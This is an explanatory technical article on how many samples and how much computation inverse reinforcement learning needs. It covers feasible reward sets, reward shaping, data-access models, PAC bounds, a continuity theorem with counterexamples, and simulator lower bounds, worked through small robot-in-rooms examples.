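# How many samples and how much computation inverse reinforcement learning needs

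## What is counted when we ask how hard inverse reinforcement learning is?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a score for each thing an agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. In IRL, an expert acts, and the learner looks for a reward under which those actions were the best available. People usually turn to IRL because they find it hard to write their goals down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where a driver balances many things at once and nobody has a formula for weighing them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a recovered reward helps explain the expert's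 choices and engineers can use it to train another agent when conditions have changed.

We can say how hard inverse reinforcement learning is only after specifying what the learner must return, which resource we are counting, and how the learner can access the environment. Published theorems differ on all three, so two formulas that look alike can describe very different amounts of work.

### A robot in three rooms

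Take a robot in a building with three rooms in a row and a charger in room 3. At each step the robot moves left or right, and if it moves into an outer wall, it stays where it is. It starts in room 1, and an episode lasts three steps.

The building is a Markov decision process (MDP) without reward. It consists of S states (the 3 rooms), A actions (2), a horizon of H steps (3), and, for every state, action and step, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the robot's current room and action, not on how it got there. Each move in this building has only one possible result, but an MDP can have moves with several. If the door between rooms 2 and 3 stuck one time in ten, a move right from room 2 would lead to room 3 with probability 0.9, and the learner would have to estimate that number from trials. Many of the samples required by the theorems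 are needed to estimate such probabilities.

A reward function r assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$ between −1 and 1 to each state s, action a and step h. Suppose r gives 1 for being in room 3 at step 3 and 0 for everything else. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The expert's policy here is to always move right.

The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that π collects on average from state s at step h until the episode ends. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and follows π afterwards. The two fit together through the Bellman equation,

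$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\right],$$

where s′ is the next state and the value after the last step is zero. The advantage of an action is $Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s)$, the gain from taking that action once instead of following π. In room 1 at step 1 the expert's policy has value 1. A move left wastes a step, after which the robot can get no further than room 2, so its Q-value is 0 and its advantage is −1.

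A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any step. This is stricter than the textbook definition, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, because it covers states that the agent never reaches. The robot starts in room 1 and cannot be in room 3 at step 2, but a policy that would move it away from the charger in that situation is still not optimal.

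An IRL problem consists of an MDP without a reward and an expert's policy. A reward is feasible if it makes that policy optimal, and the feasible reward set contains all bounded feasible rewards.

### Why the reward is never unique

The zero reward belongs to every feasible set. If the reward is zero everywhere, all values and advantages are zero, so whatever the expert did was optimal. Watching the same expert in more environments does not rule out this solution. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent with a zero reward may behave arbitrarily, so it may happen to behave exactly like an agent with some other reward in every experiment. The paper therefore requires correct identification only when the true reward is not constant.

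A less trivial ambiguity comes from shaping. Choose any function $\psi_h(s)$ of state and step, which researchers call a potential, set it to zero after the last step, and define

$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \psi_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[\psi_{h+1}(s')\right].$$

Over an episode, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except $\psi_1$ at the start state, which is the same for all policies. At any state, the Q-values of all the actions shift by the same amount, $\psi_h(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change. For the robot, let the potential be −1 in room 3 at step 3 and zero elsewhere. The robot then no longer earns a point for being in room 3 at step 3, but earns one at step 2 for moving right from room 2 or room 3. Every route through the building earns the same total as before, so no record of the expert in this building, however long, is enough to distinguish r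 from r′. In another building, where the door between rooms 2 and 3 is boarded up, the robot still earns a point under r′ for pushing right against the boards, but earns nothing under r.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such potential terms, multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other transformation may change it unless one assumes more about the MDP. The reward therefore stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress.

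Some of the ambiguity depends on how the expert chooses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, works with an expert who gets a bonus for randomness and so picks better actions more often, but not always. For that expert, a zero reward predicts uniformly random behaviour, so a visible preference for moving right rules it out. The expert's behaviour still can't reveal whether a shaping term has been added to the reward. Kang proves this by applying the argument above to a discounted, never-ending problem. The potential adds the same constant to every action's Q-value in a state, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. In this model, two rewards give the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Economists remove this remaining ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action per state is known in advance, so the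 missing information comes from the analyst rather than the expert. In a classic study of bus-engine replacement, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

### What the learner must return

Theorists have therefore defined the learner's task in different ways. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) divides the theory of sample-efficient IRL into work on the feasible set and all other work, and the second group needs dividing further.

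The learner can estimate **the whole feasible set**, meaning all the rewards that fit, and leave the choice among them for later. Metelli and colleagues take this approach and give an explicit formula for the set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity in general in a similar way, describing it under given assumptions rather than adding assumptions until one answer remains. The drawback is that working algorithms pick a single reward by some rule. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, looks for the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. Metelli and colleagues leave open how accuracy for the whole set relates to accuracy for the one reward that such a rule selects.

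**One reward good enough for planning.** This standard judges an estimated reward by how well a planner that optimises it does on the true reward. Zhao and colleagues give a sufficient condition: the estimate must come within ε of the true reward, measured in value, along some policy that is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of optimal, and it must not exceed the true reward anywhere. A planner that gets within ε′ of the best possible score on the estimate then loses at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + 2\bar\varepsilon$ on the true reward. The robot example shows why overestimates must be ruled out. Suppose the estimate is exact along the expert's route but wrongly gives 1 point for being in room 1 at steps 2 and 3, when the expert is never there. The error along the expert's policy is zero, yet a planner will keep the robot in room 1 for 2 points that don't exist and miss the real one. Underestimates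 in the same places would do no harm. The data cannot determine which feasible reward is the true one, so Zhao and colleagues prove their guarantee for a whole family of candidates at once.

The learner can aim for **a policy close to the expert's**, meaning one that scores nearly as well. It may skip the reward or use one only as an intermediate step. This target avoids the ambiguity because the same policies are good in that environment under any two rewards that no observation can separate. But the policy may not work elsewhere. If the robot moves to a building with a different floor plan, "go right" may be useless, whereas a reward for reaching the charger would still apply.

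### What the learner spends

The scarcest resource is usually the expert's effort. The expert may demonstrate whole episodes or answer queries, in which the learner names a state and the expert supplies an action. Zhao and colleagues also allow a weaker reply, a yes or no to whether the expert might take a given action. Interaction with the environment is a separate resource. It takes little effort in software but is slow and possibly dangerous on a physical robot.

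Many theorems count environment samples and expert demonstrations together. In the set-up of Metelli and colleagues, each query returns both a next state and an expert action, and the sample complexity is the number of such pairs. Their main results also assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the reported sample complexity covers only the samples needed to learn how the environment responds and does not measure how many hours of human demonstration IRL takes.

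The other quantity to count is computation. Many IRL methods guess a reward, solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for it, compare the result with the expert, and repeat. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that these inner solves account for most of the computation "as in any IRL method". That is fair for iterative methods but a little too broad, since *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* reduces the problem to a linear programme that can be solved efficiently. In iterative methods, the number of solves can grow quickly. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier method for choosing informative environments needs on the order of k times N solves at round k when choosing from N environments. With 10 environments, that is about 200 solves at round 20 alone.

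### How the learner gets its data

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the subject around three kinds of access, and *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) sorts earlier IRL results in much the same way.

With a generative model, also known as a simulator, the learner can query what happens in any state, after any action, at any step. The robot has S × A × H = 18 such combinations, so querying each once takes 18 transitions. In the online setting (some papers write "forward model"), the learner has to act from the start state and sees only what it reaches. The robot can be in room 1 at step 1, in rooms 1 or 2 at step 2, and anywhere at step 3, which makes 6 of the 9 pairs of room and step. It can therefore never observe what a move does in room 3 at step 1. In the offline setting, the learner gets a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself.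 If the data are the expert's episodes, they cover 3 of the 18 combinations, all with the action "right".

The kind of access matters more for some classes of problems than for others. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) compares simulator access with online access in ordinary reinforcement learning. For small problems in which the learner can tabulate every state, the known bounds are nearly the same. For large problems in which d numerical features describe the optimal values and the best action leads by a fixed margin, a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples polynomial in d and H, while an online learner can need $2^{\Omega(\min\{d,H\})}$. Most IRL theorems concern the tabular case, so the modest increase in samples they show without a simulator may not carry over to large problems.

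### How to read a bound

Nearly all the guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For the feasible set, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate lies within distance ε of the true set. The sample complexity is the number of observations the algorithm needs to meet this guarantee.

Reducing the error $\varepsilon$ takes much more data than reducing the chance of failure $\delta$. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so most bounds contain $1/\varepsilon^2$, and halving the error requires four times as much data. The chance of failure enters through $\log(1/\delta)$, so cutting it from 5% to 0.05% multiplies that term by only about 2.5.

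An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm on every problem in the class. A lower bound applies to all algorithms. For any algorithm, there is some problem in the class on which it needs at least that many samples. O(·) means "at most a constant times", Ω(·) means "at least a constant times", and a tilde, as in Õ(·), means that logarithmic factors are hidden as well. For ordinary reinforcement learning, *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) proves an upper bound of order $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and a lower bound of order $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. These differ by a factor of S, which would hardly matter in the three-room building, but with 10,000 states it leaves the number of episodes needed uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

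When the upper and lower bounds have the same order, theorists call the bound minimax optimal, up to the factors they have ignored, which can be large. Metelli and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for the feasible set that match up to logarithmic factors, but the constant is 8 in the upper bound and 1/1024 in the lower, a ratio of 8,192. Such results are reliable for predicting how the number of samples grows when H or S doubles, but close to useless for estimating how many samples a particular robot needs.

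Worst-case results describe the hardest problem in the class. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls classical worst-case results "rather pessimistic" and looks for measures that reflect the problem at hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a natural measure is the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. IRL has no agreed substitute, because this gap is undefined until someone specifies a reward.

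Some papers count transitions (one state, one action, one next state), and others count episodes of H transitions each. With H = 100, a bound of 1,000 episodes means 100,000 transitions. A simulator method that needs 50,000 transitions therefore needs half as many, although the number in its theorem is 50 times larger.

The formulas can be misread in the same way. To recover the full range of rewards online, Zhao and colleagues need on the order of $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when ε is small enough. With a simulator, and with δ not too small, Metelli and colleagues need on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. At H = 100, the online figure is 100 times larger as written, but 10,000 times larger when counted in transitions, because each episode contains H of them. The two papers also define ε differently. Metelli and colleagues use it to bound the error in the reward for a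 single step, while Zhao and colleagues use it to bound the error in value, which adds up over as many as H steps. To guarantee a value error of ε, the simulator method has to get each single-step reward right to about ε/H, which multiplies the number of transitions it needs by $H^2$. Both bounds then come to $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. The guarantees still differ, because the simulator result holds at every state, while the online result averages over the states that a policy visits.

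## What is the feasible reward set, and how do estimation errors pass into it?

A learner rarely knows the environment exactly. It estimates the transition probabilities from trials and the expert's policy from observed actions, then computes the feasible reward set for those estimates. The result is useful only if small errors in the estimates lead to small errors in the set. Metelli and colleagues proved that they do, as long as the rewards are bounded and otherwise unrestricted. They also found that this can fail under common restrictions, such as requiring the reward to depend only on the state.

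### From inequalities to a formula

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In its basic setting, the problem never ends, a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ (with γ below 1), and the reward R depends only on the state. In each state, $a_1$ denotes the action the expert takes.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The agent collects R(s) in state s whatever it does, so R(s) cancels when we compare actions. Action $a_1$ is therefore best exactly when the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action a. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.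 Substituting this into the comparison gives the condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also presents:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

These are S(A − 1) inequalities, all linear in R, so the average of any two feasible rewards is also feasible. But they make it hard to see what a feasible reward looks like, or how the set changes with P, because P also appears inside a matrix inverse.

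An explicit formula makes both easier to see. Metelli and a different group of co-authors found one for discounted problems in 2021, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to episodes of fixed length. The derivation is short. Suppose r is feasible and $V_h$ is the expert's value under r. By the Bellman equation, the reward for an action equals its Q-value minus the expected value of the next state. The Q-value is $V_h(s)$ plus the action's advantage. No advantage is positive, because the expert is optimal. The advantages of the actions that the expert plays also average to zero, so each of them must be exactly zero. An action that the expert never plays can have any advantage from zero downwards, which we write as $-A_h(s,a)$ with $A_h(s,a) \ge 0$. (This $A_h$ is a function, unlike A, the number of actions.) Putting these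 together,

$$r_h(s,a) = -A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert never plays } a\} + V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true for that state and step, and 0 otherwise.

Conversely, any non-negative $A_h$ and any $V_h$ with $V_{H+1}=0$ define a reward r through the formula. Backward induction from the last step shows that the Q-value of each action is $V_h(s)$ if the expert plays it and $V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)$ if not. The expert is therefore optimal, and r is feasible as long as its entries stay between −1 and 1.

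The last two terms are the shaping term from the previous section, with V as the potential. So we can build every feasible reward by starting from the zero reward, shaping it, and subtracting a penalty for actions the expert avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives the discounted version of the formula and interprets it the same way. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the formula to cases where the learner also does not know the expert's horizon, and notes that the expert's policy affects only the penalty term while the transitions affect only the shaping term. We can therefore trace errors in the estimated policy and errors in the estimated transitions separately.

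Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term. The correct sign is a minus, as a small example will confirm.

### A two-room example

In a smaller version of the robot example, the building has two rooms, the charger is in room 2, and each episode lasts two steps. The door sticks one time in ten. The expert still always moves right.

A reward for this problem has eight entries (two rooms, two actions, two steps). Let x be the reward for moving right in room 1 at step 2, and y the reward for moving right in room 2 at step 2. At step 2, moving right must pay at least as much as moving left in each room, which gives two inequalities. At step 1 in room 1, a move right earns $r_1(1,R)$ and then 0.9y + 0.1x on average, while a move left earns $r_1(1,L)$ and then x. Moving right is optimal if

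$$r_1(1,R) - r_1(1,L) + 0.9\,(y-x) \ge 0.$$

The same inequality applies at step 1 in room 2, with room 2's rewards in place of room 1's. The feasible set is the part of the eight-dimensional cube $[-1,1]^8$ that satisfies these four inequalities.

The rewards in the feasible set can describe very different goals. One gives a point for being in room 2 at step 2 and nothing else. In the formula, this reward has $V_2 = 0$ in room 1 and $V_2 = 1$ in room 2, $V_1 = 0.9$ in room 1 and $V_1 = 1$ in room 2, and a penalty of 0.9 for moving left at step 1. Another gives a point for moving right at step 1, wherever the robot ends up. A third gives a point for moving right at step 1 and another for being in room 1 at step 2. Starting from room 1, moving right then earns 1.1 on average and moving left earns 1, so the expert is optimal even though this reward gives a point for ending the episode away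 from the charger.

We can check the sign by setting $V_2$ to 0.5 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, and $V_1$ and all the penalties to zero. With the minus sign, the formula gives a reward of −0.05 for moving right from room 1 at step 1 and −0.5 for moving left. Both moves then earn zero in total over the two steps, so the expert is optimal. With a plus sign, moving right earns 0.1 in total and moving left earns 1, so the expert is not optimal and the reward is not feasible.

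### How far apart are two sets of rewards?

To measure the error in an estimated set, we first need a distance between two rewards. Metelli and colleagues use the largest difference in any entry,

$$d(r,\hat r) = \max_{s,a,h}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|.$$

The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets. For each reward in the true set $\mathcal{R}$, find the closest reward in the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, and record the worst of these gaps. Do the same from the estimated set to the true one, and take the larger result:

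$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\;\; \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

Both directions are necessary. An estimated set containing only the zero reward would include no infeasible rewards, since zero is always feasible, but it would miss nearly all the feasible ones. A set of all bounded rewards would miss nothing but be useless. Lindner and colleagues impose a similar pair of requirements and compare them to recall and precision.

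The zero reward also keeps the distance between two feasible sets at or below 1, because it is within 1 of every bounded reward. A bound of 1 or more on that distance is therefore useless.

### The continuity theorem

Metelli and colleagues compare two IRL problems that share the same states, actions and horizon but have different transitions, p and $\hat p$, and different expert policies, $\pi^E$ and $\hat\pi^E$. They define

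$$\rho = \max_{s,a,h}\,(H-h+1)\Big(\big|\mathbf{1}\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}-\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}\big| + \|p_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\Big).$$

The policy error is 1 if one expert plays the action and the other never does, and 0 otherwise. The transition error adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps left, because a mistake about where an action leads matters more when there is more reward still to collect. Their Theorem 3.2 is

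$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) \le \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The bound is at most 2ρ, so it shrinks to zero in proportion to the error. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

The proof starts with any reward r in the true set, keeps its $A_h$ and $V_h$, and puts the estimated transitions and policy into the explicit formula. This gives a new reward, $\tilde r$, that makes the estimated expert optimal in the estimated environment. Let η be the largest difference between an entry of r and the same entry of $\tilde r$. If the true and estimated experts play the same actions, the difference comes entirely from the transitions, and η is at most ρ because the value still to come is at most H − h.

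However, $\tilde r$ may have entries outside [−1, 1]. Metelli and colleagues give a ten-step example in which the true reward stays within these limits but one entry of $\tilde r$ reaches 9. Earlier analyses used $\tilde r$ without rescaling it, so the reward they constructed was not always in the bounded set. The 2023 proof divides $\tilde r$ by 1 + η, which brings every entry into [−1, 1] and, because 1 + η is positive, does not change which policy is optimal. The rescaled reward differs from r by at most 2η/(1 + η). This bound increases with η, so we can replace η by ρ. Swapping the two problems gives the other half of the Hausdorff distance.

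The published proof contains an error, but the theorem still holds. Metelli and colleagues bound the penalty $A_h$ by H − h + 1. With rewards from −1 to 1 it can be twice as large, since at the last step the expert's action may have reward 1 and the avoided action −1. The penalty matters only if the two experts play different actions somewhere. In that case ρ is at least 1, so the theorem's bound is also at least 1, and it holds because the distance cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound until the learner has identified exactly which actions the expert plays.

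In the two-room building, suppose the learner estimates that the door works with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, so 0.8 replaces 0.9 in the inequality for step 1. The most affected reward function gives 1 for being in room 2 at step 2 and −1 for being in room 1 at step 2. At step 1 in room 1, it gives 0.9 for moving left and −0.9 for moving right. With the real door, both moves have a total expected reward of −0.1, so moving right is optimal. With the estimated door, the total for moving right falls to −0.3, while the total for moving left stays at −0.1. Changing the two step-1 rewards by 0.1 each, to 0.8 and −0.8, restores the tie, and no feasible reward needs a larger adjustment. The Hausdorff distance is 0.1. For the theorem's bound, the transition error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and two steps remain, so ρ = 0.4. The resulting bound of about 0.57 is correct but nearly six times the actual distance.

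Longer episodes require more accurate transition estimates because the error is multiplied by the number of remaining steps. With H = 10 and a worst transition error of 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.18. With H = 100 and the same error, ρ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping every transition error below about ε/(2H) is enough to guarantee a distance of at most ε, and this requirement determines how many samples are needed from a simulator.

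### Rare actions

The theorem depends on which actions the expert plays (the support of the policy), not on how often the expert plays them. An optimal expert plays an action with positive probability only if no other action is better, so a 50–50 split between two actions and a 99–1 split put the same constraints on the reward.

Each extra action in the support turns an inequality into an equation. Suppose the expert in the two-room building moves left from room 1 at step 1 in 1% of episodes. Moving left must then be as good as moving right, so $r_1(1,R)-r_1(1,L)+0.9(y-x)$ must equal zero. A learner that has never seen the expert move left requires only that the expression be at least zero. Its estimated set includes, for example, a reward with $r_1(1,R)=y=1$ and $r_1(1,L)=x=-1$, where the expression equals 3.8. The nearest truly feasible reward is 1 away, which is the largest error possible.

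The earlier bound by Lindner and colleagues defines the policy error as the difference in probability multiplied by the penalty. In this example that is about 0.04, far below the real distance, so the bound fails when the supports differ. Comparing the supports avoids this problem.

The learner must therefore see every action that the expert plays, at every state and step. If the expert plays an action 1% of the time, the learner needs about 300 queries in that state to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the expert plays it one time in a million, the learner needs about three million. No fixed number of queries is enough for every expert, so Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert plays each action either never or with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$, a known constant.

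They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. In their construction, the expert always plays the same action, except that in one state, at one step, it may also play another action with probability $\pi_{\min}$. The learner doesn't know which state and step to watch. Even if it knows all the transition probabilities, it needs on average at least

$$\frac{SH}{8\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

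queries, each returning a single expert action. For small $\pi_{\min}$ this grows like $1/\pi_{\min}$. The bound does not contain ε, and it applies to any ε up to 1/2, because missing an action produces an error of 1 and a looser target of, say, 0.3 instead of 0.1 does not help. An expert known to be deterministic is easy by comparison, since one query for each state and step, SH in total, reveals the whole policy.

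The assumption seems a poor fit for human demonstrators. If someone presses the wrong button once in a thousand trials, that action enters the support, and the formula then requires it to be exactly as good as the correct action. To exclude it, the learner needs a way to distinguish mistakes from equally good actions, which this theory does not provide.

### Three restrictions that break continuity

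The continuity theorem allows a different reward for every state, action and step. Many methods restrict the reward, and Metelli and colleagues give a counterexample for each of three common restrictions. The counterexamples below follow the derivations in their appendix, because the shorter versions in the main text contain misprints.

When rewards depend only on the state, a small error in the estimated transitions can leave every feasible reward far from the true one. For example, an agent begins in state $s_0$ and moves to $s_+$ or $s_-$, where it collects a reward at step 2. Action $a_2$ leads to each with probability 1/2, and action $a_1$, which the expert plays, leads to $s_+$ with probability 1/2 + ε/4. The reward in $s_0$ is the same for both actions, so $a_1$ is optimal only if the reward in $s_+$ is at least as large as in $s_-$. The true reward could be 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$.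 If the learner estimates the probability as 1/2 − ε/4, a total transition error of ε, then $a_1$ appears to lead to $s_-$ slightly more often, so the reward in $s_-$ must be at least as large as in $s_+$. The closest such reward to the true one is 0 in both states, which is a distance of 1 however small ε is, even when ε = 0.02 and the learner has only mistaken a probability of 0.505 for 0.495.

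If rewards can depend on the action, the problem disappears. The learner can keep 1 and −1 for the two end states and explain the expert's choice by raising the reward for $a_1$ by ε/4 and lowering the reward for $a_2$ by ε/4. State-only rewards don't allow this small correction, so the large rewards have to change.

A time-homogeneous reward, which is the same at every step, causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent starts at home, acts for two steps, and cannot return once it leaves. Action a keeps it at home with probability 1/2, and action b with probability 1/2 + ε/4. The expert plays b at step 1 and, if still at home, a at step 2. Let the true reward at home be 1 for a and 1 − ε/12 for b, and let the reward for being away be 1/2. At step 2, a is better because its reward is higher. At step 1, b's immediate reward is ε/12 lower, but b raises the chance of staying home by ε/4, which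 adds ε/8 to the expected reward at step 2, so b is better.

Suppose the learner estimates that b keeps the agent at home with probability 1/2 − ε/4. The choice at step 2 still implies that the reward for a is at least as high as the reward for b, and since rewards cannot change over time, the same holds at step 1. Choosing b at step 1 then makes sense only if the reward for being away is at least as high as the reward for playing a at home. The true values are 1/2 and 1, respectively, and the nearest values that satisfy the new condition are 3/4 for both. The set has moved by at least 1/4, again for any ε. If rewards could vary by step, a slightly higher reward for b at step 1 would be enough to explain the choice.

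The third restriction, a fixed margin, requires every action the expert avoids to be worse by at least β. It is a natural way to exclude uninformative solutions such as the zero reward. In the earlier example with states $s_+$ and $s_-$, suppose the agent now stays in the state it reaches and collects a reward at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. Suppose also that action $a_1$ leads to $s_+$ with probability 1/2 + ε, and that the margin applies only to the choice in $s_0$. The gap between the actions is largest, at 2 + 2ε(H − 1), when the reward is 1 for $a_1$, −1 for $a_2$, 1 per step in $s_+$ and −1 per step in $s_-$. If β equals this gap, the true problem just meets the requirement. But if the learner estimates the probability as exactly 1/2, both actions have the same chance of reaching each state, so the gap can be at most 2 and the estimated feasible set is empty. With ε = 0.01 and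 H = 101, the required margin is 4, twice the largest gap possible in the estimated environment.

Metelli and colleagues' published definition also permits exact ties. Under that definition, the estimated set contains the zero reward, so it is not empty, but continuity still fails. The true reward just described assigns 1 to $a_1$ and −1 to $a_2$, while every reward in the estimated set assigns the same value to both, so the distance is 1.

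### What this means for methods with restricted rewards

In the published version, Metelli and colleagues argue that if continuity fails, a learner cannot efficiently recover a restricted set by estimating the transitions. They add that state-only rewards may still be learnable in other ways. The counterexamples support this narrower conclusion. In the state-only case, the learner must determine which of two nearly equal probabilities is larger. If they differ by Δ, that takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every problem. If $a_1$ led to $s_+$ with probability 0.9, a small estimation error would not change the answer. The difficulty arises when the expert chooses between actions with almost the same consequences. A learner can check for this by testing whether its uncertainty about the transitions is large enough to reverse a comparison.

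A softer restriction can also help. In the state-only example, letting the two actions' rewards differ by as little as ε/2 removes the jump. Requiring a fixed margin β may rule out every reward, whereas a method that looks for the widest available margin always finds one. Metelli and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Komanduru and Honorio, who proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds a state-only reward with margin β. But that result concerns a single reward, not the whole set, and it assumes that the agent can reach every state in one step with at least some minimum probability.

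How much the jump matters depends on what the learner does with the reward. A learner that reverses the values of $s_+$ and $s_-$ and then plans in the original environment will choose $a_2$ instead of $a_1$, which loses only ε/2 under the true reward. That loss is acceptable for methods that guarantee only a policy close to the expert's, such as the original apprenticeship learning algorithm. But if another environment has one action that always leads to $s_+$ and another that always leads to $s_-$, an agent that plans with the reversed reward will go to $s_-$ every time and get −1 instead of 1.

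## How many samples does the feasible set take with a simulator?

Keeping the error in every transition distribution below about ε/(2H) is enough to recover the feasible set to within ε. Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ over n trials, so each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step needs on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trials. The total is roughly $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

The rough count doesn't account for errors adding up across the probabilities in each transition distribution, of which there can be up to S. It also doesn't rule out an algorithm that needs fewer samples. Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023 that the errors do add up, which raises the number of samples needed by up to another factor of S, and that no algorithm can improve on the resulting growth rate by more than logarithmic factors.

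### The lower bound

Suppose an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC for the feasible set and already knows the expert's policy. Suppose also that δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. According to Theorem 5.1 in the preprint, there is then a problem on which the algorithm needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac15S\right)$$

single transitions if the dynamics can vary over time, meaning that the same action in the same state may have different consequences at different steps. If the dynamics are fixed, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ and 1/1024 becomes 1/512. A learner that knows the dynamics are fixed can pool its samples from all H steps, which saves a factor of H.

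The published version of the theorem gives only the growth rates, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, each multiplied by $\log(1/\delta)+S$, and adds the condition ε ≤ 1/64. The numerical example below shows why the constants had to be removed.

The two terms in the brackets come from two separate families of hard problems.

### One bent coin among many

The $\log(1/\delta)$ term comes from problems that amount to testing coins. The agent passes through a start state and lands at random in one of many middle states. There, every action works like a fair coin, leading to $s_+$ or $s_-$ with probability 1/2 each, and the agent then stays in that state until the episode ends. The expert always plays action $a_0$.

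In the base problem, all the coins are fair. In each alternative problem, one coin is biased, so that in one middle state $s_*$, at one step $h_*$, one action $a_*$ other than $a_0$ leads to $s_+$ with probability 1/2 + ε′.

A bent coin changes which rewards are feasible. Take a reward that pays 1 per step in $s_-$ and −1 per step in $s_+$. Playing $a_*$ now lowers future reward by $2\varepsilon'(H-h_*)$. If the immediate reward of $a_*$ is higher by exactly this amount, the two actions tie and the expert's choice of $a_0$ is still optimal. With a fair coin, the same reward would make $a_*$ the better action. To restore the tie, the two immediate rewards have to move towards each other by $\varepsilon'(H-h_*)$ each, so the feasible sets of the two problems are at least $\varepsilon'(H-h_*)$ apart.

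Metelli and colleagues choose ε′ so that this distance is at least 2ε. An estimated set then can't be closer than ε to both true sets, so an accurate learner must find out whether the coin is bent. When more steps remain after the toss, a smaller bend separates the sets by 2ε, and smaller bends are harder to detect.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives the number of tosses. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which measures how strongly data from P tend to count against Q. For any event B with complement $B^c$,

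$$P(B)+Q(B^c)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)}.$$

Let P describe the learner's data when all the coins are fair, let Q describe its data when one is bent, and let B be the event that the learner decides in favour of "bent". The left side is then the sum of the two error probabilities. Both must be at most δ, so the KL divergence must be at least $\log\frac{1}{4\delta}$. Each toss of the suspect coin contributes at most $8\varepsilon'^2$ to it, and all other queries contribute nothing. The learner therefore needs at least

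$$\frac{1}{8\varepsilon'^2}\log\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

tosses of that coin on average.

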